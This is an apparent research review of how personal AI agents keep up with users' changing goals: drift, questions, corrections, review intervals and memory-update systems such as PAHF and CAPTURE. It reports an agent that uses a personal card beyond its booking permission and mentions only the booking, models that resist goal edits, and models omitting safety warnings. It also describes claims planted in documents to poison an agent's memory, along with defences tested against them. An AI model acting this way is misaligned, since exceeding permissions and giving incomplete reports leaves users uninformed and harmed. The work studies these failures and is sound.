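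The agents seemed to be copying their own past behaviour. When Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with filler text of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instruction was probably not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's earlier responses with nonsense and kept the rest of the conversation, drift grew with the number of nonsense responses. They call this evidence suggestive because most of the correlations were not significant. If the explanation is right, it could also apply to stale goals. Ruth's agent, for example, has two years of accepted evening calls to copy.

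Newer models resist this kind of pressure much better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the investment test with more recent models from several companies and found almost no drift over 30 rounds. They then had each model take over from GPT-4o mini, an older model that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. In a simulated emergency department, nearly all the models recovered, so the danger depends a good deal on the setting. Inherited drift matters for personal agents because a provider can replace the model, and the new one then inherits a record of what the old one did.

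Menon and colleagues also tested a situation similar to a user editing her instructions. After the agent had pursued profit for 15 rounds, they changed the goal in its standing instruction to low emissions, without adding a message to point out the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched, as did Claude when it reasoned before answering. So if Ruth rewrote a line about evening meetings in her custom instructions, some models might keep following the pattern in their history.

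Resisting drift can conflict with noticing change. In the investment tests, a good agent ignores hints that it should want something else, whereas in HorizonBench a good model acts on them. The hints differ mainly in who gives them. An email from Ruth's director that praises people who take late calls is pressure from someone else, while a message from Ruth about nurseries is evidence about her own life. A personal agent reads both, sometimes in the same inbox, and has to treat them differently. None of these tests combines pressure from other people with evidence from the user.

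### What the tests leave out

Nearly all of these results come from simulated users, whose preferences change when a program changes them. A simulated user can't stay undecided for a month, or claim to want one thing while doing another. Zhang and colleagues studied sessions with real users, but judges had to infer afterwards what those users had meant.

The stakes are also low. In HorizonBench, a model chooses a reply but takes no actions. The conversation topics come from an earlier study of AI companions, and about three-quarters of the conversations involve emotional support, shared storytelling or romance. The shopping and banking tests do involve actions, but mistakes don't affect real users. The tests also prompt the models with questions, whereas a personal agent would have to recognize unprompted that a two-year-old arrangement needed to be reviewed.

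Overarching goals are almost entirely missing from these tests. The restaurant owner's change from stories to plans affects how an assistant should talk to her, but it doesn't make a dozen other arrangements pointless, as a change in an overarching goal could. HorizonBench can change up to five linked preferences at once, but it tests them one at a time, so it doesn't show whether a model that has learned of one change would then find the rest.

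No test here follows a user for more than six months. The investment simulations represent years, with each round standing for three months, but they run in one continuous session. Experiments with real people are shorter. The controlled studies of chatbot users that Mitchell and colleagues describe lasted three to twelve weeks, and they measured effects on the users, such as loneliness and dependence, rather than whether the chatbot kept up with changes in their goals. If such a study began when Ruth's baby was born, it could easily end before she went back to work and had to choose between bedtime and the evening calls.

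## Asking, correcting and scheduled reviews

Ruth's agent may not work out for itself that evening calls have become a problem. It can still find out by asking her before it accepts the next one, or from her complaint afterwards. Failing that, they can review her arrangements on a fixed date, whether or not anything seems wrong. These methods catch different mistakes, and all of them take some of her time.

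### Questions and corrections in one loop

Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, built PAHF (Personalized Agents from Human Feedback), a system that both asks questions and learns from corrections. Most of the team work at Meta or Princeton University. PAHF keeps short notes about each user in ordinary language and follows the same steps for every task.

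In one example, a user called Kate asks for her favourite drink. The agent first searches its notes. If it finds nothing relevant and the request is unclear, it asks her which drink she prefers and records her answer (Coke) before acting. If Kate is happy with the result, the agent leaves its notes unchanged. If she objects, a language model checks whether her objection contains any personal information worth keeping. If it does, the agent rewrites the closest existing note or adds a new one.

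Kate later objects twice, for different reasons. One day the agent brings her Coke, and she explains that she prefers tea when she is sleepy. Her taste has not changed, but the agent's note lacked this condition. On another day the agent follows its updated notes and brings her tea, but the notes are out of date because she has since switched to coffee.

The agent didn't ask on either occasion because it asks only when it finds a gap in what it knows. It can tell when it has no note about drinks, but a stale note gives it a clear answer, so the request no longer looks ambiguous. Liang and colleagues describe an agent in this state as "confidently wrong". Their own instructions encouraged this, since they include a worked example in which the agent has a note that the user's favourite drink is Coke and fetches one without asking. Similarly, if Ruth's agent has a note that evening meetings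 are fine, it has no reason to check with her about an invitation for 7 p.m.

### A limit on the number of mistakes

Liang and colleagues prove that, under strong assumptions, the expected number of mistakes by an agent like this is at most of the order of

K + γTm⁻ᵏ

Here T is the number of tasks, K is the maximum number of times the user's preferences change during those tasks, and γ is the share of tasks that are ambiguous. A task is ambiguous if even the best guess from what the agent knows has at least some fixed chance of being wrong. For each ambiguous task, the agent may ask up to k questions, each with m possible answers.

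The K term comes from corrections. After each change, the agent makes one mistake, the user corrects it, and the agent then gets things right until the next change. The other term comes from questions. Each question divides the probability of a wrong action by at least m, so after k questions that probability is at most m⁻ᵏ. This bound applies to γT tasks.

Suppose the agent does 1,000 tasks, a fifth of them ambiguous, while the user's preferences change five times. If it asks two questions with four possible answers on each ambiguous task, and the constants that "of the order of" leaves out are all one, the limit is

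5 + 0.2 × 1,000 × 4⁻² = 5 + 12.5 = 17.5 mistakes

The real constants could be larger, so the figure is more useful for comparing the two terms than as a forecast. The same numbers also show how quickly extra questions lose their value:

| Questions per ambiguous task | Questions in total | Limit on mistakes in ambiguous tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 200 |
| 1 | 200 | 50 |
| 2 | 400 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 600 | 3.1 |

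The first 200 questions lower the limit on mistakes by 150, but the third 200 lower it by only about nine. The five mistakes that follow changes in preference remain however many questions the agent asks, because it doesn't notice anything to ask about at those moments.

Liang and colleagues use a simple case to show why an agent needs corrections. A user wants one of two things and switches to the other at a random moment, and nothing the agent sees reveals when. No task looks ambiguous, so the agent never asks. If it also ignores corrections, it can only guess in advance when the switch will come, and it will average at least 250 mistakes over 1,000 tasks, while an agent that learns from its first correction will make at most one.

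The proof assumes that users answer truthfully, that every question narrows the options by the full factor of m, and that the user corrects every mistake. It also assumes that one correction is enough to put the agent right until the next change, which is unlikely when an overarching goal changes. For example, when Ruth complains about a call at bedtime, she says nothing about dawn flights. If each change affected four arrangements and she had to correct them one at a time, five changes would lead to 20 mistakes.

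### What happened when preferences changed

To test PAHF, Liang and colleagues used language models to simulate 40 users who wanted a robot to fetch things or put them away, mostly around the home, and 20 users who wanted help with online shopping. In the shopping test, though, fixed rules generated the corrections. The agents could ask at most one question per task.

The experiment had four phases. The agents first learned each user's preferences from scratch, then took a test on new tasks without any questions or corrections. Liang and colleagues then changed the users' preferences and gave the agents the original learning tasks again, with different right answers. Finally, the agents took a second test without feedback. The table shows the share of tasks they got right in the two tests:

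| What the agent could learn from | Household, before the change | Household, after | Shopping, before | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no memory) | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both (PAHF) | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

The paper's text reports 67.9% and 70.5% as household results after the change, but its results table shows they come from the test before the change.

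After the change in the household tasks, an agent that could only ask questions did worse than one with no memory. It seldom asked, because its notes already seemed to contain the answer. Agents that learned from corrections recovered, and letting them ask questions as well made almost no difference (68.8% against 68.3%, within the margin of error). Questions were more useful at the start of the experiment, when the agents knew nothing about the users and would otherwise have had to learn from mistakes.

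A stale memory was worse than none partly because Liang and colleagues changed the household preferences by reversing each user's outlook. One user who had wanted herbal tea when drowsy, believing that rest cures tiredness, now wanted an energy drink. A real change would usually leave many notes correct, as Ruth still wants a house after her child is born. In the shopping test, where the changes were random, the agent that could only ask questions scored 56.0%, about twice the score of the agent without memory. Random changes can leave some old preferences in place, and products with several features may also have given the agent more to ask about.

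The household pattern appeared again when Liang and colleagues used different models. They ran the main test with GPT-4o as both agent and user. Questions alone scored 35.1% after the change when GPT-4.1 replaced GPT-4o as the agent, and 30.4% when it replaced GPT-4o as the user. Both models are now old, and a newer one might reason better about its notes, but a note as brief as "likes herbal tea" would give it little to reason from.

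The simulated users were also unusually helpful. They objected to every mistake, and in the published examples they explained that their preferences had changed and said what they now wanted. Ruth might just decline the meeting herself without telling her agent why. Corrections also come only after a mistake, which hardly matters when the mistake is over a cup of tea but does when Ruth misses a bedtime she can't get back.

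### Reviews that don't wait for a mistake

A scheduled review gives the user a chance to mention a change before the agent acts on the old goal again. Chen and colleagues, who introduced alignment dialogues in 2023, suggested periodic check-ins as one way to start them. In their example of the man who has tired of his exercise schedule, though, he starts the dialogue himself. The agent asks whether he has lost the motivation to exercise. He still wants to exercise but would like more variety, so the agent adds swimming.

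Chen and colleagues showed six invented situations, with sample dialogues, to 13 people in two online focus groups. Participants tended to react badly when the agent moved from a practical problem to general questions about what mattered to them. One couldn't see the point of being asked whether convenience was important. Another understood that the agent was trying to learn, but still found the question unfriendly. Participants also disliked wording that sounded like a judgement or a punishment, and preferred an agent that suggested alternatives and explained its advice.

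Participants disagreed about how often the agent should ask. One wanted it to offer exercise every time, even on tiring days, while another wanted it to move the session without asking. A third would uninstall an agent that kept going after a clear request to stop. The participants were young (26 on average) and were reacting to scripts, so the study is better evidence about how to word a review than about whether reviews find stale goals.

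Their dislike of abstract questions makes it harder to review their overarching goals. But if an agent asked Ruth only about the evening calls she keeps turning down, she could still bring up her family without having to rank her values.

Some research suggests that reflection improves what people tell an agent. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) argues that people often form preferences only when a new situation makes them think, and cites consumer research in which people gave more stable answers after considering trade-offs. Molinaro and colleagues cite a study in which reflective goal setting made workers more productive. They also cite evidence that people who value an active role in setting their goals don't necessarily think about their priorities regularly, which is one reason to schedule reviews. In another study they cite, people were more likely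 to act on goals they had written themselves than on AI-written goals that were just as relevant and better worded. So an agent might do better to ask Ruth what she wants now than to show her a polished list to approve.

Students in *GROW* (2026), a study of regular check-ins with an AI coach, liked the coach mainly because its reminders and visible progress helped them follow through on their goals. Even when they talked about stress, the conversation usually led back to a next step or a renewed commitment. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026) found that an AI coach helped mainly by making people feel accountable, and less by helping them choose goals that suited their own motives.

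Accountability could make a review less reliable. If Ruth feels answerable to her agent, she may work harder towards the senior job but find it more awkward to admit that she no longer wants it. A review is meant to find out whether the user still has a goal, so progress towards that goal is a poor measure of whether the review works.

Regular check-ins can also be clumsy. In *Having Lunch Now* (Abbas, Rho and colleagues, 2025), 12 people spent 14 days with an agent that started regular conversations about their plans. The agent could be rigid, take its turn too early, and promise too much.

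### How often to hold a review

The best interval between reviews depends on how long a review takes, how often the user's goals change, and how much harm an outdated goal does. A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how these factors combine.

Let T now stand for the months between reviews and k for the minutes each review takes. Suppose the user's goals change λ times a month on average, and each stale goal costs her c minutes a month until the next review. The reviews themselves take k/T minutes a month. A change can come at any point between two reviews, so a stale goal lasts T/2 months on average, and stale goals cost λcT/2 minutes a month. The total is

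C(T) = k/T + λcT/2

A longer interval makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The total is lowest where its slope, −k/T² + λc/2, is zero, which gives

T = √(2k/(λc))

If a review takes 10 minutes, Ruth's goals change about once every ten months (λ = 0.1), and a stale goal wastes 20 minutes of her time a month, the best interval between reviews is √10, or about 3.2 months. Reviews and stale goals then take up a total of 6.3 minutes a month. She doesn't need to be precise, because the total is 7 minutes or less for any interval from two to five months. It would be 11 minutes with monthly reviews and nearly 13 with yearly ones.

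Because of the square root, a goal that does four times as much harm when it is stale needs reviewing only twice as often. Corrections can allow longer gaps between reviews. If Ruth's complaints end three-quarters of stale goals almost at once, λ falls to 0.025 for the changes that have to wait for a review, and the best interval doubles to 6.3 months. The calculation optimistically assumes that a review finds every stale goal. λ is the least certain number, since the best evidence on how quickly people change concerns everyday preferences rather than goals.

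An event can also prompt a review. *SPEAR* (Long and Chilton, 2026), a position paper on how people and agents stay aligned, describes a traveller who agrees to use a less convenient airport if it saves at least $100. If the agent saves this as a default and the traveller keeps accepting it, the rule may outlast the reason for it. The paper suggests that the agent ask, "Keep the $100 airport trade-off for future trips?" Similarly, if the traveller uses a personal card while the company's payment account is unavailable, the agent can ask whether to switch back when the account is working again.

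The calculation assumes that a stale goal does harm at a steady rate, which is reasonable for unwanted meetings but not for an expensive action that the user can't undo. Suppose that two months after the last review, Ruth's agent is about to pay a non-refundable £3,000 fee for a management course. If the goal behind the course changes at a rate of 0.1 a month, the probability that it has changed since the review is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18%, and the expected loss is about £540. Even if such a goal changed only once in ten years on average, the expected loss would be about £50, which is still a lot to risk to avoid a one-minute question. A review the following month would come too late, so the agent should check with her just before it pays. Molinaro and colleagues similarly argue that clarification matters most when different readings of a request would lead to substantially different commitments.

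Asking whether Ruth still wants the course doesn't settle how to pay for it. Long and Chilton describe an agent that has permission to book a flight but finds that the company's payment account has expired. It uses the traveller's saved personal card and reports only that it has booked the flight. The agent treated permission to book as permission to choose how to pay. A review of the traveller's goals wouldn't reveal this error, because she still wants to go.

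### The cost of being asked

Some questions are more of a nuisance than others. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, measure the cost of a conversation to the user as

cost = Σ (1 + e + w)

The sum covers every optional question the agent asks. The effort of reading and answering a question is e, and w is higher for questions less worth asking. Both range from 0 to 1, so each question adds between 1 and 3 to the sum. A language model rates how easy each question is to read, out of 20, and how valuable it is, out of 10. A clear question that only the user can answer might get 18 and 9, which adds 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2. A rambling question about a price listed on the product page might get 8 and 1, which adds 1 + 0.6 + 0.9 = 2.5. People also compared conversations with the same number of questions. When they saw a difference in effort, their judgment of which conversation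 took more matched the measure 75% of the time.

In one study, eight models handled customer-service and shopping tasks for simulated users who gave details only when asked. Without a limit, the agents asked an average of 2.84 questions per session. Limits of one to three questions reduced the burden on the user by 36% to 73%, and the agents kept 86% to 94% of their task scores. Instructing the agents to ask sparingly had much less effect on the burden. The models that asked most did not necessarily gain most from asking. GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 got more than twice as much benefit per unit of burden as any other model.

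The researchers reduced the cost by another 13%, with little loss in score, by having the agent drop questions whose answers it could look up or find in a record of the user's earlier answers. This works within a single session, when the earlier answers are minutes old. Over months, it could stop the agent from asking the questions that would reveal an outdated goal. Ruth answered the question about evening meetings two years ago, so the agent would not ask it again. The cost measure has the same flaw, because it counts a question as less valuable if the user has already answered it.

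More questions can also make users less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked 180 people to make everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or a smart lock, with an AI assistant's help. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before answering. Everyone received one correct answer and two that each broke a requirement in the instructions. For example, the assistant might suggest a professional fitter for the lock, as the participant wanted, but one who couldn't come within the required week.

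People who had answered the assistant's questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the assistant's answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones. They were more likely to miss errors in parts of the decision they had been asked about than in other parts. Their general trust in the assistant did not change, so a survey about trust would probably not have shown the problem.

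Liang and colleagues treat questions and corrections as complementary, but this experiment suggests that questions can make corrections less likely. In a small pilot for the same study, only 6 of 21 people spotted an answer that broke a requirement. If a user notices each mistake with probability p, the agent makes 1/p mistakes on average before the first correction. With p = 1/4, the five changes in the earlier example would lead to 20 mistakes instead of five, and the limit would rise from 17.5 to 32.5.

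An agent can make its mistakes easier to notice without asking anything. Long and Chilton suggest that it should say that a flight costs $350 and arrives 30 minutes after the requested deadline, rather than only that the flight is confirmed. Ruth's agent could similarly tell her that it had accepted a 7 p.m. call because she once said evenings were fine. She could then correct both the decision and the reason for it at once.

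People also differ in how much they want to be involved. In *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026), participants kept diaries of times when an AI system's behaviour didn't match their values. Some recorded none, and participants with more technical experience were more willing to experiment with fixes. The study suggests that involvement should perhaps be optional, so that it doesn't burden people who don't want it. However, an empty diary could mean either that the system behaved well or that the person didn't notice when it didn't.

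Participants in Chen and colleagues' focus groups often asked why the agent couldn't just learn from their behaviour. Chen and colleagues reply that watching people reduces their privacy and asking them questions requires effort from them, but that an agent can hardly get things right without doing either. If Ruth turned off both tracking and reviews, her agent would have fewer ways to discover a stale goal, so it would have more reason to ask her before paying the £3,000.

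## Updating the stored record of a user's goals

Suppose an agent has recorded that Ruth is fine with evening meetings. She then tells it, "I can't do the 7 p.m. call on Tuesday, it's bedtime." Her message contradicts the record, and the agent has to decide what, if anything, to write down.

Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, trained a small model to choose among six responses whenever a new claim about the user arrives. Each would leave Ruth with a different record:

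| Response | What the agent would do with Ruth's message |
|---|---|
| Keep | Leave the entry alone and treat Tuesday as an exception |
| Add | Write a separate entry that her child's bedtime is around seven |
| Narrow | Limit the entry to meetings that start after 8 p.m. |
| Replace | Retire the entry and record that she no longer takes evening meetings |
| Hold | Save the claim but not act on it until something else supports it |
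| Ask | Find out whether she means this call or all calls at bedtime |

### Why the evidence and the record disagree

The right response depends on the reason for the contradiction. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes between errors, changes over time, and differences in context. The agent should correct an error, but if what Ruth wants has changed, it should only mark the entry as no longer current. If she objects only to calls at bedtime, both the entry and her message are true, and the agent should narrow the entry.

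An agent that marks an entry as out of date, rather than deleting it, can restore the entry if it misread the change and can still explain why it accepted all those calls last year. Deletion also may not remove everything the agent derived from the entry. If the agent used it to write a summary that describes Ruth as flexible about her hours, that summary remains. The framework therefore recommends linking each summary to the evidence behind it, so that when one entry is corrected, the agent can find others that may need correcting.

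Rewriting the record frequently also has risks. The same paper cites research in which a language model repeatedly rewrote an agent's memories, which became more useful at first and then less so. Unedited records of what had happened remained competitive. An agent that condensed Ruth's messages into a profile every month might keep "accepts evening meetings" but lose "while the American office needs me".

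Developers can also train an agent to manage its own record. In *Agentic Memory*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave an agent tools to add, update and delete entries, then trained it by reinforcement learning, which strengthens the sequences of actions that score well. In each training episode, the agent comes across useful information in casual conversation, has to ignore irrelevant messages, and then faces a task that depends on what it saved. The final score gives equal credit to every step. Agents trained this way did better than other memory systems on five tests of long tasks. But the user doesn't change her mind in any of the three stages, so the training offers little practice with contradictions. A wrong deletion from Ruth's record also might not cause harm until months later, too late for the episode's final score to reflect it.

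### Entries that fade at different speeds

A passing wish shouldn't stay in the record as long as a commitment does. Hossain and colleagues' system, also called CAPTURE, sorts entries into three layers. The stable layer holds values that change over months, the contextual layer holds preferences tied to one project or setting, and the transient layer holds goals for the current session. The agent's confidence in an entry falls as time passes without new support for it:

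confidence = c₀ × σ × e^(−γd)

Here c₀ is the agent's confidence when it wrote the entry, d is the number of days since something last supported it, and γ is now the layer's daily rate of decay. The factor σ, between 0 and 1, is an adjustment that the system learns. Without that adjustment, a stable entry keeps e^(−0.01 × 30), or about 74%, of its original confidence after 30 days. The layers differ greatly:

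| Layer | γ | After 7 days | After 30 days | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.01 | 93% | 74% | 3% |
| Contextual | 0.1 | 50% | 5% | almost nothing |
| Transient | 0.5 | 3% | almost nothing | almost nothing |

In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the separate layers helped the agent follow its users' genuine changes. Without them, the share it followed fell by 5.4 percentage points. When the researchers let the system learn the three rates itself, all three moved towards 0.08, and the share fell by 3.1 points.

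Even the slowest of these rates looks too fast for an overarching goal. If Ruth didn't mention the house for a year, the agent's confidence would fall to 3% of what it was, even if she wanted the house as much as ever. With a rate of 0.001, it would fall to 69%. Hossain and colleagues chose each rate from three candidates by trying them on simulated histories of 12 to 20 events, typically eight hours apart. Such short histories can't show how quickly an agent should lose confidence in something it heard last year.

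Fading is also a weak defence against stale goals. When CAPTURE searches its record, confidence makes up only 20% of an entry's ranking and similarity to the current situation 55%, so an old entry about evening meetings could still rank near the top when an invitation for 7 p.m. arrives.

The agent overwrites a stable entry only after the user makes two clear statements in separate sessions, or three in one session. This rule would keep a single late-night remark after a bad day from changing Ruth's recorded career plans. It would also delay recording a real change if she said only once that her family now came first. The agent holds an unconfirmed claim for about 14 days and drops it if nothing supports it in that time, but Ruth could easily go two weeks without returning to the subject.

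The agent can avoid the delay by asking. CAPTURE gives each of the six responses a probability p and asks the user when the probabilities are too evenly spread, which it measures by their entropy:

−Σ p ln p > 1.24

If the agent gives 50% to replacing the entry, 30% to narrowing it and 20% to keeping it, the entropy is 1.03, which is below the threshold, so it acts without asking. If it splits the probabilities 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% among four responses, the entropy is 1.28, which is above the threshold, so it asks. Hossain and colleagues set the threshold so that the agent would ask at most once in twelve interactions. However, the threshold is the same whatever the stakes. An agent that was 90% sure Ruth still wanted the £3,000 course would pay for it without asking, just as it would order her tea if it were equally sure she wanted it.

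### Claims that didn't come from the user

Agents read web pages, emails and shared documents, and a statement in any of them can end up in the record as though it were the user's own preference. Sometimes somebody has planted it there deliberately. Two easy clues might help the agent recognise such a claim: the channel it came through, and the time since anything last supported the entry it contradicts. Hossain and colleagues prove that any rule which uses only these clues will make a minimum number of mistakes:

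share of planted claims accepted + share of real changes rejected ≥ 1 − δ

Here δ measures how well the clues separate real changes from planted claims when an opponent makes them look as alike as possible. It is 0 if the clues look the same for both and 1 if the two sets of clues never overlap.

If a rule accepts a share A of real changes and a share B of planted claims, its two error rates add up to (1 − A) + B, which equals 1 − (A − B). The gap between A and B can't be larger than the difference between the clues for real changes and those for planted claims, because the rule uses only those clues.

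Suppose 70% of Ruth's real changes reach the agent in her own messages and 30% through documents, such as meeting notes. Of the planted claims, 40% arrive in her messages, because she has pasted in text from elsewhere, and 60% through documents. The share arriving through each channel therefore differs by 0.3 between real changes and planted claims. An agent that trusts only her messages accepts 40% of the planted claims and rejects 30% of the real changes, so its two error rates add up to 70%. If it accepts everything, or nothing, the sum is 100%. No rule based on the channel alone can bring the sum below 70% against this opponent.

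Hossain and colleagues checked the result on 480 pairs of real and planted claims, matched for topic and timing. Against the one opponent they tested, the clues differed by about 0.335 between real and planted claims, so the rates of accepting planted claims and rejecting real ones had to total at least 0.665. A filter that trusted only the user's channel had about that total, accepting 20.8% of the planted claims and rejecting 45.6% of the real changes.

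An agent can do better by looking at the whole history, including whether Ruth has already begun to move away from the old entry. Hossain and colleagues estimate that this lowers the minimum against the same opponent to 0.386 or less. Asking Ruth avoids the limit entirely because her answer is new evidence, although the proof assumes that nobody can tamper with her answer.

The main test used 480 simulated histories from 96 users whom the system had not met in training:

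| Method | Real changes followed | Planted claims that succeeded | Jokes, typos and weak hints saved as changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour the most recent statement | 85.7% | 51.6% | 41.2% |
| Replace any entry that a new claim contradicts | 81.5% | 34.8% | 24.1% |
| Trust only the user's channel | 74.1% | 20.0% | 19.6% |
| Simpler model with the same training | 82.1% | 15.9% | 12.4% |
| CAPTURE | 83.5% | 11.5% | 8.9% |

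A planted claim succeeded if it entered the agent's active memory and then changed a response. CAPTURE's main advantage is in blocking these claims. For real changes, its 95% confidence interval, 80.6% to 86.2%, includes the results of three of the other four methods. The simpler model without layers achieved most of the same protection, so much of the improvement comes from training on labelled examples. The ability to narrow an entry made a large difference when users wanted different things in different settings. CAPTURE narrowed the entry in 71% of those cases, compared with 4% for the method that replaces contradicted entries.

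The protection weakened against an opponent who knew how the system worked and adapted to it. Planted claims then succeeded 24.7% of the time against CAPTURE and 22.1% against the channel filter, a difference too small to show which defense is better. When twelve outside testers wrote their own planted claims without seeing the system, 18.3% succeeded against CAPTURE.

Users signalled most of the real changes that CAPTURE missed indirectly, rather than stating them. Ruth's message about finding a nursery signals a change in this way, so better defences against planted claims may not help with the hardest part of tracking her goals. On HorizonBench, which has no planted claims, CAPTURE scored 0.78 for revising outdated beliefs, and the method that favours recent statements scored 0.79. CAPTURE was better at resolving contradictions, scoring 0.72 to the other method's 0.58.

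All the percentages in the table come from invented conversations written by language models. The program that planned each history also determined the correct response, and human annotators agreed with the program 83.6% of the time. Hossain and colleagues say the figures are for comparing methods and do not predict how often an agent would fail in use.

They also collected conversations from 40 people over two to three weeks, had them label the preferences that the system extracted, and replayed the conversations to each method with planted claims inserted. CAPTURE again did best, and 12% of planted claims succeeded. But whenever it asked a question, the researchers answered with the participant's own label, so it never received a vague or mistaken reply. Participants also labelled only what the system had extracted, which leaves out any change the system missed.

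### How much one piece of evidence should count

Even when a message certainly comes from Ruth, the agent has to decide how much to change its estimate of her goals. One refused call shouldn't outweigh two years of accepted ones, but that history shouldn't prevent the agent from changing its estimate.

A simple model treats the strength of a goal as a number that wanders. Between observations, it moves by a random amount with variance q. Each observation, such as Ruth's reply to an invitation, shows its current value plus noise with variance r. A tiring week or a badly worded message adds noise, while a gradual loss of interest in the senior job is movement. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) uses the standard method for such problems, the Kalman filter, which updates an estimate like this:

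new estimate = old estimate + weight × (observation − old estimate)

weight = M / (M + r)

M is the predicted variance, which measures how unsure the agent is just before the observation. The observation reduces that variance to Mr/(M + r), and the goal's next movement adds q. After many observations, M settles at the value where the two effects balance:

M = Mr/(M + r) + q

Multiplying out gives M² − qM − qr = 0, and the positive solution is

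M = (q + √(q² + 4qr)) / 2

With q = 1 and r = 4, M is (1 + √17)/2, or about 2.56, and the weight is 2.56/6.56, or 0.39. *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family* (2025) gives an equivalent result with the noise scaled to 1, so only the ratio of q to r matters. If r stays at 4, the weight depends on q as follows:

| Variance of the goal's movement, q | Weight on each new observation |
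|---|---|
| 0 | 0 in the long run |
| 0.1 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.62 |

The first row describes an agent that assumes goals never change. If it starts with no prior estimate, it gives the first observation a weight of 1, the second 1/2 and the hundredth 1/100, so it eventually stops learning. Suppose Ruth's willingness to take evening calls was 8 out of 10 for her first 100 replies and then dropped to 2. After five more replies, this agent would still estimate it at 7.7, while an agent that gave every new reply a weight of 0.39 would estimate it at 2.5.

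The weight should also depend on how long the user has been silent. While no evidence arrives, the estimate stays the same, but its variance grows by q at each step. With q = 1 and r = 4, an agent that had heard nothing for ten steps would give the next observation a weight of 0.74. So if Ruth hasn't mentioned the house for a year, the agent shouldn't conclude that she wants it less, but it should be less sure of its estimate and give more weight to her next remark about the house.

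It is hard to tell q and r apart. Three refused calls could mean that Ruth's replies vary a lot from week to week, or that her goal has moved. *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity* points out that the weight should be smaller when there is more noise and larger when there is more movement. In *A simple model for learning in volatile environments*, Piray and Daw (2020) added a second rule to the filter, which learns how fast the quantity is changing by correcting its errors in the same way as the first. An agent could use a similar method to learn that Ruth's taste in food changes faster than her wish for a house.

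Representing a goal as a number that drifts over time suits gradual changes better than sudden ones. The birth of a child can change several goals at once, and even a weight of 0.39 would then leave the agent wrong for several calls. After such an event, the agent should temporarily raise q for the goals the event might affect, or ask the user about them. The formula also assumes that the noise is random. If Ruth's director regularly persuades her to accept calls she would rather refuse, more observations will make the agent more confident in the wrong estimate.

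### Recording what each entry is for

An agent can't see what else should change from an isolated entry, however well it weighs the evidence about evening calls. In 2026, Molinaro and colleagues at Microsoft proposed a goal layer that would link each task to the broader goals it serves. Answers to "why" and "how" form these links. Each goal could also hold answers to five more questions: what the person wants, who is responsible, who else is involved, when and where. The agent can use missing answers to decide what to ask about.

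Each goal would also carry a status (in progress, completed or abandoned), a history of its changes, and a note of where it came from. The layer would separate goals the user has endorsed from goals the system has inferred. Part of Ruth's record, soon after the birth, might look like this:

| Goal | Why | Where it came from | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get a more senior job | Not recorded | Ruth said so | In progress |
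| Accept evening meetings | Senior job | Ruth said so | In progress, may conflict with family |
| Be present for her family | Not recorded | The agent inferred it from messages about the baby | Not yet endorsed |
| Save £400 a month | House | Ruth said so | In progress |

Molinaro and colleagues argue that an inferred goal should remain a suggestion until the person accepts it. Even before Ruth accepts the goal in the third row, the agent could reasonably use it as a reason to check with her before accepting another 7 p.m. call, but not as a reason to cancel her management course. If she later gave up the senior job, the agent could follow the links to find everything that served it.

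The links also help the agent choose among the six responses. If it knows that Ruth accepts evening meetings because she wants a promotion, it can suggest narrowing the entry to the few calls that her director attends. Without that reason, the agent could only offer her a choice between all evening meetings and none.

Keeping such a record up to date would be a lot of work. Molinaro and colleagues acknowledge that people can't endorse every small revision, and that some work, such as research, needs goals that stay deliberately vague. Testing the layer would also be hard, because even people's own reports of their goals are incomplete and change as people think about their goals. A clear record of someone's goals is also more revealing than scattered messages. If Ruth used the agent through her employer's account, an entry marking the senior job as abandoned could harm her if her director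 saw it. The proposal, still untested, calls for limits on who can see each goal.

### Preferences applied where the user never meant them

An accurate, current entry can still do harm if the agent applies it too widely. Ruth might say "keep it short" while boarding a train. Months later, she asks whether to move her house savings to another account, and the agent, still following her earlier request, gives a short answer that leaves out the early withdrawal charge. She can't correct the omission because she doesn't know about it.

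Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, measured how often this happens with 100 everyday questions on topics like health, money and safety. Each question came with a few saved facts about the user and two or three points the user needed to know. In one, a person with a petrol generator and an attached garage asks where to put the generator to keep it dry, and the answer should warn about carbon monoxide. Cahyono kept each question and its facts the same and changed only what the assistant remembered about the user's preferences.

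Adding the line "Prefers short, simple answers" made all five models leave out more:

| Model | Answers missing a needed point, without the preference | With the preference | Made the user's choice for them, with the preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% | 33% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% | 15% |
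| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% | 3% |

Between 78% and 96% of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. The last column covers 20 questions where the right answer depends on the user's priorities, such as whether to take the train or fly with two small children. The models picked an option without explaining the trade-off more often when a preference for short answers was stored than when it wasn't, in which case they did so in at most 3% of answers.

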